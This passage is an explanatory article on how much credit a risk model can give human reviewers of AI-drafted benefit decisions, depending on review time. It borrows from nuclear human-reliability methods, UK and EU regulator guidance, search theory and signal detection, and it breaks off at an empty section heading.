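# Setting a minimum review time for counting human oversight in a risk model

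## What it means to give human review credit in a risk model

Many organisations let software draft a decision and have a person check the draft before it takes effect, for example in credit approval, recruitment, medical diagnosis and welfare. To estimate how much harm such a process will do, analysts need a figure for the share of the software's mistakes that the person will catch. That figure goes into a risk model, which calculates how often a process goes wrong and how much damage follows. The *reliability credit* is the amount by which the model's risk estimate is reduced because a person reviews the item.

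Credit for human review depends on the reviewer having had enough time to find errors. Someone who approves a page of text two seconds after it appears has not read it, and a model that counts that approval as a check includes protection that does not exist. One remedy is a *time floor*, a review time per item below which the model gives no reliability credit. The right floor depends on how quickly detection improves with time, how much there is to check in each item, and how much harm a missed error does.

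### Review as a barrier

In a risk model a reviewer is a barrier. Errors arise at some rate, the barrier stops a share of them, and the rest get through:

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − detection)

An *escaped error* is an error that was in an item when it reached a reviewer and was still there when the item was released. Detection (D) is the share of faulty items in which the reviewer finds the error.

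The running example is an invented benefits office whose reviewers check 1,000 AI-drafted benefit decisions a day. Each draft has 240 words and four figures that the reviewer must compare with the claimant's record. About 2% of the drafts contain an error, which makes 20 faulty drafts a day. All 20 reach claimants if reviewers detect none of them, but only 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 do if reviewers detect 90%. The reliability credit for 90% detection is therefore 18 fewer errors a day, a tenfold reduction.

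The factor (1 − D) is a *human error probability*, a term from reliability engineering for the probability that a person fails at a defined task when called on to do it. Here the task is to find the error in a faulty draft, and having the draft open on a screen is not enough. Only the 20 faulty drafts require the reviewer to do this, so the probability is calculated over those 20. If a reviewer misses 2 of them, the human error probability is 2 out of 20, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 drafts instead would give a failure rate of 0.2%. By that measure, a reviewer who missed all 20 errors would have a failure rate of only 2%, even though their human error probability is 100%.

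The formula assumes that a reviewer who finds an error will also stop it, which can be wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a case of failed oversight in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors were formally allowed to override the category, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An advisor in such an office might notice a wrong category and still let it stand. In that case the credit should be zero, however good the advisor is at finding errors.

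A single value of D also ignores that some errors are harder to find than others. The EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users overlook. A detection rate measured on obvious mistakes will be too high for a mix that includes subtle ones, such as a plausible but wrong income figure.

### What hurry does to the estimate

The simplest risk model uses one fixed value for D, however the reviewers work that day. At one minute per draft, the benefits office takes 16 hours and 40 minutes to review its 1,000 drafts. At ten seconds per draft, it takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes. With D fixed at 90%, the model predicts two escaped errors in both cases. If detection at ten seconds is really 30% (a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic), 14 errors escape, seven times the model's estimate.

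A fixed detection rate is also least accurate on the busiest days. If the number of drafts doubles to 2,000 and the staff stays the same, each draft gets half the time. A fixed rate of 90% predicts that escaped errors will double as well, from 2 to 4. But if halving the time lowers detection to 60%, then 16 of the 40 errors escape, an eightfold rise. Higher volume lowers detection by reducing the time per draft, so a modeller who treats the two as independent will underestimate escaped errors when volume is high. The solution is to replace the constant with a detection function, D(t), the probability that a reviewer who spends time t on a faulty item finds the error. This probability starts near zero and rises towards a ceiling as t increases.

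Real cases are consistent with the direction of this effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. The EDPS paper also cites Cummings (2017), a study of decision aids in aviation, for the point that time pressure can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Neither account gives a detection rate, so neither can supply the D(t) a model needs.

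### Time used and time available

*Time available* is how long the situation allows a reviewer to spend on an item, and *time used* is how long the reviewer actually spends. A reviewer with three minutes available may approve an item after eight seconds, because the software is usually right or because the reviewer wants to go to lunch. Too little time available is therefore enough reason to deny credit for the review, but having plenty of time is not enough to grant it.

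The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study on automated hiring tools in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager uses software that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they count as solely automated decisions even though a person clicked on each one.

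Averages hide this sort of thing. If the benefits office logs 1,000 minutes of reviewing for 1,000 drafts, the mean is a comfortable-looking minute. The same mean results if reviewers give half the drafts 110 seconds and the other half ten. If ten seconds is too short to find anything, then the slow half is the only half with a working barrier, and the extra 50 seconds spent there cannot rescue errors in the other. A time floor therefore has to apply to time used, item by item. (Nuclear safety analysts, who have their own rules for crediting operators in a hurry, mostly start from time available.)

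### Why approving everything looks accurate

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed error* is a faulty draft that the reviewer approves. A *false alarm* is a sound draft that the reviewer rejects or changes. The barrier formula counts only missed errors, but false alarms also do harm, and which is worse depends on the setting. The EDPS contrasts a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a clinic that fails to detect a breast cancer. In the benefits office, a false alarm may delay a payment that somebody needs. It also takes up time the reviewer could have spent on other drafts.

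False alarms also matter because a reviewer can achieve a high detection rate without checking anything. A reviewer who rejects every draft detects 100% of the errors, and one who decides by tossing a coin detects about 50%. So a detection rate is evidence of checking only to the extent that it exceeds the rate at which the same reviewer rejects sound drafts.

Overall accuracy, the share of all drafts that the reviewer handles correctly, is worse still as a measure. Here are three invented reviewers, each given the office's 1,000 drafts, 20 of them faulty:

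| Reviewer | Errors found | Errors escaped | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Checks carefully (90% detection, 5% false alarms) | 18 | 2 | 49 | 94.9% |
| Rejects half at random | 10 | 10 | 490 | 50.0% |

The reviewer who approves everything has the highest accuracy. Because 980 drafts are sound and only 20 are faulty, a person can be right 98% of the time without reading any of them. Day-to-day experience will not correct the habit. If errors fall at random, someone who approves 50 drafts in a row without reading them has about a 36% chance of having let no error through, and may conclude that the method works. The EDPS adds that rare errors make reviewers less vigilant over time, a pattern it calls well documented in supervisory work.

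Agreement rates are ambiguous in a related way. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably takes this figure as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement, but the figure is not enough to tell. If the algorithm was right 95% of the time, officers who judged every case correctly would agree with it 95% of the time, and so would officers who overrode one recommendation in twenty at random. An evaluator would need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell these officers apart.

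### What regulators ask for

Data protection law already contains a rough version of the idea that a bad enough review should earn no credit. Under the UK's general data protection regulation (UK GDPR), a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and significant decisions of this kind require extra safeguards. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guidance page on automated decision-making (ADM), lists approving or refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effect, so it would cover the invented office. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data behind the decision.

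That last criterion implies a minimum review time, because a reviewer has to look at the four figures to take them into account. The ICO does not work out what that minimum is.

An office that is short of time also cannot solve the problem by checking fewer drafts more slowly. With 1,000 reviewing minutes a day, it could give five minutes each to 200 drafts. Even at 95% detection, it would catch about 4 errors and miss about 16, because the other 800 drafts would get no review. The ICO wants its criteria applied to every decision about a person and regards ad hoc spot checks as insufficient. The EDPS is more open to sampling where volumes are high, but notes that reviewers then see decisions only after they have taken effect, and that errors in the unsampled cases may never be found.

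Of the two regulators' documents that deal with review time, the EDPS paper of September 2025 is the more explicit. The EDPS tells organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review" and says that the amount varies with the decision. Confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. The EDPS also wants external auditors to check whether operators have enough time to intervene meaningfully. The paper gives no figure in seconds or minutes. The phrase "within seconds" appears in a passage about poor working conditions, where it describes how fast social media moderators have to judge harmful content.

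The UK document, the ICO's *Human review*, is a page of the regulator's audit toolkit. It calls for a manageable caseload and enough resources for reviewers to "give appropriate time to their tasks". It sets no number of seconds or minutes either. Some of its other requirements are more useful to a modeller. Organisations should document target accuracy rates and the error they will tolerate, and should log each override with the reasons for it. As an option, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. A documented tolerance at least gives the modeller a target for the barrier formula. The modeller can estimate D from a test with known faults, but not from an override log alone, because the log omits errors that nobody noticed.

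The ICO's newer draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), doesn't set a minimum review time either. Its only firm time limit is a month to act on a request from someone who challenges an automated decision. That is a deadline for replying and doesn't determine how long a reviewer should spend on the file. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the statutory code that will build on it is due no earlier than 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

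Regulators had some reason to leave out a minimum review time. Their guidance covers tasks from glancing at a photograph to assessing a mortgage, and any single figure would be far too long for some and far too short for others. But the formula needs a number, not a word like "appropriate", so an office that wants to claim credit for its reviewers has to work out its own minimum from the drafts they check and the errors they are supposed to find.

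## How nuclear safety analysis decides when hurried human action counts

Nuclear engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about how much time people need for their actions to count in a safety analysis. When a fault develops in a reactor, either an automatic system or a person has to respond, for instance by starting a pump. An analysis that relies on a person must show that they will have enough time. Some rules set a fixed minimum time before human action counts. Others give a probability of failure that falls as the available time grows. The rules were written for control rooms, so a benefits office cannot simply copy the figures, but the reasoning behind them is useful.

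### Fixed minimum times

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) published the first edition of its standard on the subject, ANSI/ANS-58.8, in 1984. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, that edition contained simple timing requirements, with conservative margins, for early design work. Designers used them to decide whether they could rely on operators to start a safety system or had to automate it.

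The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets the minimum times that a plant's design must give operators for the safety analysis to count their actions. It applies to design-basis events (the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for) in which the reactor shuts down automatically. If the design gives operators less than the minimum time for an action, the designers must automate the action or change the plant so that the action can wait longer.

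These intervals include a margin beyond the time the work is expected to take, so that plant safety does not depend on a crew performing better than usual. Under the standard, crews should be able to act faster, and ANS states that the intervals are not a basis for setting actual action times in procedures or training. A time floor for reviewers could work the same way. Some people might well find an error in less time than the floor, but the risk model would not depend on that.

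The current edition of ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions. It shifts the emphasis from meeting a standard interval to showing how much time a particular action needs.

The best-known fixed minimum is 30 minutes, from SSG-2, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) guide to safety analysis. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) quotes the passage in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), its guidance for inspectors. SSG-2 says that a conservative analysis should give operators no credit for diagnosing an event and starting the response until a cautiously chosen time has passed. That time "may be 30 minutes for control room actions or 60 minutes for field actions", and the analyst should justify and validate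 it for the specific reactor design. The IAEA's wording therefore gives 30 minutes as an example, although ONR also describes SSG-2 as requiring it. Even after that time, the guide adds, operators should get credit only if the analyst can show that the conditions allow the action, including the written procedures, training and access to information.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered its own time criterion but eventually decided against new requirements, as NRC's *Item B-17* recounts. Staff identified the issue in 1978, when some plants relied on operators to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another before a storage tank ran dry. In a 1982 evaluation, they assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. On those assumptions, a hurried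 operator was 100 times as likely to fail as the automatic controls. The staff gave the issue medium priority but said that a better analysis could raise or lower the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100.

According to the General Electric paper, the NRC hoped to use the revised ANS standard to resolve the issue. In 2000, however, the staff closed the issue without new requirements, concluding that plants had already addressed it through better training and licensing, plant-specific simulators, plant-by-plant risk examinations, and emergency procedures that operators can follow without first diagnosing the problem. The NRC judged that these measures had made operators reliable enough, and some of the measures also reduce the time operators need, so the decision isn't evidence that time is unimportant.

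### One regulator with two treatments

ONR applies the 30-minute assumption to one type of analysis but does not require it in another. *Design-basis analysis* checks, under cautious assumptions, whether the plant would survive each of a defined set of faults. In this analysis, ONR expects that no human intervention should be necessary for about 30 minutes. *Probabilistic safety analysis* estimates how often accidents of all kinds would happen by combining the frequency of faults with the probability that each barrier fails. For this, ONR wants best estimates, and its guide says analysts do not have to assume 30 minutes for detection, diagnosis and planning.

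An invented case shows how the cautious version works. An alarm sounds at minute 0 because the plant needs a safety system, which has to start by minute 25. The operators need 12 minutes to notice and diagnose the problem and plan a response, then 5 minutes to carry it out. They would probably finish at minute 17, with 8 minutes to spare. Under ONR's scheme, however, the analyst cannot start counting the 5 minutes of action before minute 30, so the calculated finish is minute 35 and the operators get no credit. If the plant could wait until minute 40, they would get credit. If the diagnosis took 45 minutes, the analyst would start counting the action from minute 45, because 30 minutes is only a minimum.

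ONR says that the 30-minute period is "not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need, because any such figure would depend on the event and the plant. The period is a design principle that rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It is meant to make designers build safety systems that can work without operator action during that time.

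Under ONR's principles, operators may start a safety system themselves during the first 30 minutes, or try to restore one that has failed, but the analyst leaves their help out of the calculation. Operators must not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who spots an error in five seconds should correct it, even if the office's risk model gives no credit for reviews that short.

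ONR also accepts that 30 minutes can be too cautious. Its example is a crane driver who sees a fault or hears an alarm while moving a load. The driver is already engaged in the task, the faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop. An analyst might therefore credit the driver with acting in much less than 30 minutes.

ONR uses a cutoff for design and a graded estimate for calculating risk because the two serve different purposes. A designer who wrongly trusts operators may build a plant with too little automatic protection, so it is safer to assume too little of them. When comparing risks, however, treating every early action as worthless would exaggerate the risk from accidents in which operators usually succeed, and could draw money away from worse ones. The reliability credit for a reviewer is a number in a risk model, so the graded estimate is the closer match,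 although an office may still want a cutoff as well.

### SPAR-H and its multipliers

A graded estimate needs a rule that connects time with the probability of failure. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), a widely used method, provides one in a short table. The analyst multiplies a base error probability, which is 0.01 for diagnosing a problem, by eight factors for the conditions, one of which is available time. *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2014) lists the levels of available time for diagnosis while the reactor is at power. The last column assumes that the other seven factors are neutral.

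| Level | Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too short, whatever the operators do | None: failure is certain | 1 |
| Barely adequate | Two-thirds of the average time required | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | Sufficient on average | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra | One to two times the nominal time, and more than 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expansive | More than twice the nominal time, and more than 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

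In the table, the human gets no credit below a cutoff, and above it the error probability falls tenfold with each level. The step between the top two rows is the weak spot. Operators with slightly too little time always fail, while those with two-thirds of the average time are supposed to succeed in nine cases out of ten.

Laumann and Rasmussen object to this step. The time multipliers are meant to match a table in THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an older method from which SPAR-H takes many of its values. THERP gives an error probability of 0.5 when operators have had less than 10 minutes since the alarm. With a base error probability of 0.01, that would be a multiplier of 50, but SPAR-H has no such level, and Laumann and Rasmussen found no argument for leaving it out. They also cite Reer and Sträter's comparison of several methods, all of which put the error probability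 at 0.5 for the first minutes after an event, though they differed on how many minutes that lasts.

They propose adding a level for extreme time pressure with a multiplier of 50 and removing the multiplier of 0.01, which they consider very optimistic. They describe the proposal as work in progress and have not yet worked out how many minutes belong to each level. Still, the multiplier of 50 makes a large difference where it applies. If the invented benefits office borrowed these probabilities for its 20 faulty drafts a day, 2 would get through at an error probability of 0.1 and 10 at 0.5.

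According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, the developers took multiplier values from THERP and other sources where they could and extrapolated the rest using expert judgement. At least some of the other multipliers are therefore not measurements of time pressure either.

Laumann and Rasmussen also criticise SPAR-H for putting time pressure under stress rather than available time, although a shortage of time is what usually causes it. They cite a study in which analysts' ratings of the two factors correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis tasks. An analyst may therefore penalise the same hurry twice. An office that builds its own model of review could make the same mistake if it lowered the chance of detection for short review times and then lowered it again for a heavy workload, when the workload reduced detection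 by shortening the reviews.

### Feasible and reliable actions

A time estimate usually comes from watching somebody do the job, so analysts must decide how many successes are enough. The NRC's 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) covers what operators do outside the control room during a fire, such as opening a valve by hand. It defines an action as *feasible* if operators can perform it within the time available, and as *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate and under somewhat varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

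A demonstration leaves out conditions that can slow people down in a real fire. A door may be locked or a handwheel stiff, there may be smoke, noise or water on the floor, and the person who has to act may be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they react to danger. To cover this, the NRC asks for extra time on top of the demonstrated time. It calls this margin a surrogate for accounting for the uncertainties directly. A panel of experts met twice in 2004 to work out how large the margins should be.

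The margin approach has limits. The NRC expects justification to be easy when the action is simple and several hours are available. When the action is complicated and tens of minutes at most are available, it says a deterministic evaluation, which passes or fails an action as a whole, may not be possible. The analyst then needs a probability.

In the benefits office, a supervisor who times one experienced reviewer checking a draft correctly in 45 seconds has shown that a 45-second review is feasible. To call it reliable, the office would need similar results from its other reviewers, on difficult drafts as well as easy ones, and late in the workday.

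### The probability of running out of time

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, replaces the margin with a calculation. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set it out for the agency, and the NRC's 2022 manual gives worked numbers. The method separates two ways of failing. Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. Pc is the probability that people make a mistake even though they have enough time. The overall human error probability is

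P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt assumes that people work at a normal pace. If hurry makes them careless, the analyst accounts for that in Pc, where time pressure is one of 20 factors to consider. The manual thus treats each effect of time separately, a distinction that Laumann and Rasmussen found missing in SPAR-H.

To calculate Pt, the analyst treats both the time available and the time required as uncertain. For each possible value of the time available, the analyst takes the chance that the crew needs longer, weights it by how likely that value is, and adds up the results. The manual recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, which has a long tail of slow cases and so fits the observation that most crews finish at around the same time while a few take much longer.

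In the manual's example, half of all crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times are lognormal, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The logarithms of the medians are about 3.0 and 3.4, and the spreads of the logarithms are 0.11 and 0.094:

z = (3.4 − 3.0) / √(0.11² + 0.094²) ≈ 2.76

A standard normal variable exceeds 2.76 with a probability of 0.0029, so Pt is about 0.3%. If Pc were 1%, the overall error probability would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.9971, or about 1.3%. Most failures would then come from mistakes rather than lack of time.

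The result is sensitive to how the analyst models the time available. The manual repeats the calculation with other distributions for that time and gets 0.6% with a normal curve and 2.5% with a Weibull curve, another common choice in reliability work. If the analyst fixes the time available at exactly 30 minutes, Pt drops to 0.013%. The NRC warns that using a single value this way underestimates the risk.

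The spread of the time required matters even more. When an analyst has only one estimate of that time, the manual offers a standard spread of 0.28, which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from the completion times of control-room actions. With a median of 20 minutes and a fixed 30 minutes available, this spread gives a Pt of 7.4%, more than 500 times the 0.013% that the narrower spread gives. A reviewing office that knows only its average time per draft has a similar problem, because the average does not show how many drafts need far longer.

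The same shortcut can estimate how much timely action a cutoff ignores. In the invented case above, the operators typically finished at minute 17 and had until minute 25. With a spread of 0.28, they would run out of time in about 8% of cases. ONR's design rule gives them no credit, whereas a probabilistic analysis would credit them with finishing in time in about 92% of cases, before allowing for mistakes.

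SPAR-H gives operators with two-thirds of the average time a 10% chance of failing at diagnosis. Pt gives the same operators about a 90% chance of not finishing, assuming they work at a normal pace and their times have a spread of 0.28. Part of the difference is that people can speed up under pressure, which Pt ignores by design. But an analyst who used one method without checking the other could be wrong about the most hurried cases by a factor of nine.

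### What carries over to reviewing drafts

All of these methods compare the time a task needs with the time before harm occurs. That comparison is reasonable in a control room, because an alarm has sounded, the crew knows something is wrong, and they have every reason to keep working until they finish or the deadline passes. A benefits reviewer decides when the task is over and has no such reason to keep checking a draft that looks fine, so the reviewer may spend far less time than is available.

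An analysis of review has to compare the time required with the time used, because entering the time available instead can make near-certain failure look like near-certain success. Suppose that a full check of one of the office's drafts takes a median of 60 seconds, and borrow the spread of 0.28 for illustration. The probability that the check needs longer than the ten minutes available is practically zero, but the probability that it needs longer than the eight seconds the reviewer spent is practically one.

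If the office substitutes time used for time available, it also has to compare time used with time needed draft by draft, or at least for groups of similar drafts, because a conscientious reviewer takes longer over a difficult case. A plant's deadline, by contrast, does not move when a crew is slow. If half the drafts need 40 seconds, half need 90, and the reviewer always spends exactly the time needed, every check is complete. But an analyst who treated the distributions of time used and time needed as independent would pair a 90-second draft with a 40-second review a quarter of the time, and conclude that 25% of the checks were too short.

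Partial work also counts for more in review. If operators are halfway through starting a cooling system when the deadline passes, they have failed. A reviewer who compares only two of the four figures before approving the draft will still find half of the errors, assuming an error is equally likely to be in any of the four and the reviewer never misses one in a figure they compare. Pt would count all these reviews as failures, which is a good reason to measure detection at different review times instead of only asking whether the reviewer finished.

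A more serious difference is that the benefits reviewer gets no alarm. ONR starts its 30 minutes when the plant indicates to the operator that it needs a safety system. A faulty benefit decision comes with no such indication and looks like the 980 sound ones. The NRC's manual lists conditions for crediting people who correct an earlier mistake, which is more or less a reviewer's job. There must be a way to correct the failure, someone responsible for watching for it, enough time left, and cues from which people can recognise that something has failed. In the benefits office, the cue is a mismatch between the draft and the claimant's record, and only a reviewer who looks at both can see it. Time spent with the record closed should therefore not count towards checking the figures.

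The manual also warns that a correction is less likely to work when it relies on the same context as the original failure. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary of the record has this problem. If the software misread the claimant's income, the summary will probably contain the same wrong figure, and ten minutes of careful reading will not reveal the error.

The reasons for the 30-minute rule do not transfer well to draft review either. The rule protects against the confusion that follows a sudden emergency, whereas reviewing drafts is repetitive and the reviewer is more likely to stop expecting to find anything. ONR's exception for the crane driver is also a poor argument for trusting very quick reviews. Like the driver, the reviewer is already engaged in the task and has a simple action to take, but only the driver gets a clear signal that something is wrong and sees straight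 away whether stopping worked.

A 30-minute minimum would require 500 hours of review a day for the office's 1,000 drafts. SPAR-H's "extra" level also requires more than 30 minutes, so the office could not reach it either. SPAR-H's best error probability, 0.0001, would mean one escaped error in about 500 working days, but a table for reactor operators does not justify that claim about clerical checking. The spread of 0.28 describes control-room crews, and the NRC cautions that it may be too optimistic for nuclear workers outside the control room. It is even more likely to be too optimistic for people comparing income figures.

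The office can borrow the structure of this calculation. Human review can receive credit only if there is enough time for it, and the office must separately estimate the chance of a mistake despite enough time. ONR similarly tells inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one. The model should use a review time that most reviewers can repeat, because a time that one person managed once shows only that the review is feasible.

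The office can also follow nuclear practice when credit for human review is refused. If a nuclear operator cannot support a claim about its staff, ONR expects it to change the claim, the design or the way the plant runs. An office whose reviewers have eight seconds per draft could have software compare the four figures with the record, or it could release fewer decisions a day. It has more direct evidence than a power station for deciding which change is necessary. Reactor accidents are so rare that analysts depend on simulators and expert judgement, but the office handles about 20 faulty drafts every day. It can also add known errors and time how long reviewers take to find them.

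## Measuring how detection rises with review time

To give credit for review time, an office needs to know what share of errors its reviewers find at ten seconds per draft, at one minute and at four. A common form for the detection function, where t is the time spent on a faulty draft, is a curve with three parameters:

D(t) = λ(1 − exp(−(t − δ)/τ)) for t > δ, and D(t) = 0 otherwise

The *onset time*, δ, is the review time below which detection is no better than guessing. It covers tasks such as opening the claimant's record and working out what the draft is about. The *ceiling*, λ, is the detection probability that reviewers would approach with unlimited time. It is below 1 if they would miss some errors however long they looked, such as a wrong figure that also appears in the only summary they see.

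The *time constant*, τ, describes how slowly detection rises after the onset, and it is larger for harder items. In each further τ seconds of review, the reviewer finds about 63% of the errors they could still find.

Suppose that the invented benefits office has δ = 20 seconds, τ = 60 seconds and λ = 0.95. A 60-second review lasts 40 seconds past the onset, so D = 0.95 × (1 − exp(−40/60)) = 0.95 × 0.487, or about 46%. The same calculation for other review times gives:

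| Time per draft | Detection | Escaped errors a day | Reviewing hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0% | 20 | 5.6 |
| 60 s | 46% | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| 120 s | 77% | 4.6 | 33.3 |
| 240 s | 93% | 1.5 | 66.7 |

Increasing review time from one minute to two adds about 17 hours of work a day and catches 6 more errors. Increasing it from two minutes to four adds twice as many hours but catches only 3 more errors. Even with unlimited time, one error a day would still escape because the detection rate has a ceiling.

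### Where the curve comes from

The exponential part comes from search theory. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the field to the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines during the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out the exponential law of detection in 1946.

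If a searcher looks once per second and each look has an independent 1 in 60 chance of finding the target, the chance of finding nothing in 60 looks is (59/60)^60, or 36.5%. The exponential formula with τ = 60 gives exp(−1), or 36.8%, and the two results converge as the looks get shorter and the chance per look shrinks in proportion. The formula therefore describes a searcher with no memory, who is as likely to find the target in the next second as in the first if the target is still unfound.

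In *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, Koopman (1956) developed the methods for applying probability to detection. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called the assumption of an exponential detection curve fairly realistic in many military applications but said it had "definite drawbacks in others". He worked out how to spread search effort without assuming any particular curve.

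In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren used a curve of this shape, with an onset and a ceiling, to describe how accuracy grows with the time people take to respond. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* (Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues, 2014) gives his equation, which has a rate β where the formula above has 1/τ. It also quotes his caution that nobody knew the correct mathematical form for any mental process and that the exponential should be "taken solely as an example".

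Colin Drury applied the idea to factory inspection in a 1975 paper on sheet metal, and developed his model further with Spitz in 1978. The model separates the time spent searching for a possible fault from the time spent on everything else, such as deciding whether it is a fault. Search time follows a roughly exponential distribution, and the other time shifts the curve of detection against time to the right. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger relate the curved part to a limit on the inspector's resources and the flat part to a limit on the information in the item. More time eases only the first limit.

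They tested the model on 416 airport screeners, each of whom judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing an improvised bomb. They fitted the exponential curve to each screener's response times. The fit (r², where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.82 for correctly reported bombs and 0.80 for false alarms. This is decent support for using the exponential as a working description, but weaker support for preferring it to other curves, because they report no comparison with another shape and many smooth rising curves would fit such data fairly well. Their graph also can't be used to estimate the maximum detection rate, because they multiplied the detection figures by an arbitrary constant for security reasons.

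Training also changed the screeners' curve. Those who had trained on a computer program were better at telling bombs from harmless objects, and their correct detections took 5.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* explains that such results don't contradict the trade-off, because asking people to hurry is a different kind of intervention from improving quality. Hurrying moves people along their existing curve, while training can give them a better one. An office should therefore measure a new curve after it retrains its reviewers or redesigns their screen.

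*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's law to the checking of AI drafts. An AI reviewer checked financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and it could make only a fixed number of lookups in the source documents. With 25 faulty briefs at each level, it caught 0% of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. An exponential with a constant of 3.1 lookups fitted the results slightly better than a straight line. But it predicts 62% at three lookups, which is too high, and 95% at nine, which is too low because nine lookups were enough to check every figure. The experiment tested only one AI model, so it provides little evidence about how fast people find errors. It does show that the detection curve can bend the way the theory predicts without matching the predicted values.

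### Detection and false alarms

Hurried reviewers may reject more drafts by guessing, or approve drafts they haven't had time to check. The office therefore has to measure, at each review time, both the *hit rate* (the share of faulty drafts a reviewer rejects) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound drafts the same reviewer rejects).

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a single measure of how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones:

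d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.05) = −1.64. The careful reviewer from the earlier comparison, with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, has a d′ of 2.9. The reviewer who rejects half of all drafts at random has a d′ of 0.

Two hypothetical reviewers each have 60 seconds per draft and reject 70% of the faulty ones. The first also rejects 10% of the sound drafts, while the second rejects 50%. Their hit rates are identical, but d′ is 1.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

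The barrier formula needs a probability, and d′ is not one. A simple correction for guessing gives a probability directly. It assumes that a reviewer either finds the error or rejects the draft at the false-alarm rate:

D = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

This gives 67% for the first reviewer and 40% for the second. The assumption suits clear-cut checks, such as whether a figure matches the record. For matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant's explanation is plausible, d′ is the better measure because the evidence comes in degrees. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of how people process Mandarin sentences, shows the usual procedure. The researchers calculated d′ from acceptable and unacceptable sentences at several response times, then fitted the exponential curve to the results.

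An office that fits its curve to d′ has to choose a false-alarm rate to convert d′ back to a detection rate. At 5% false alarms, a d′ of 1, 2 and 3 corresponds to detection rates of 26%, 64% and 91%. Equal increases in d′ therefore don't produce equal increases in detection, so a curve that is exponential in d′ is not exponential in detection, and the office can't use parameters fitted to one in a curve for the other.

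If a reviewer approves everything, d′ can't be calculated, because the hit and false-alarm rates are both zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Analysts often correct for this by adding half a rejection to each count and one to each total. With 20 faulty drafts and 980 sound ones, that correction would give a reviewer who did nothing a d′ of 1.3 instead of 0, purely because the two groups differ in size. With equal numbers of faulty and sound drafts, it gives the correct value of 0.

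### Very short reviews

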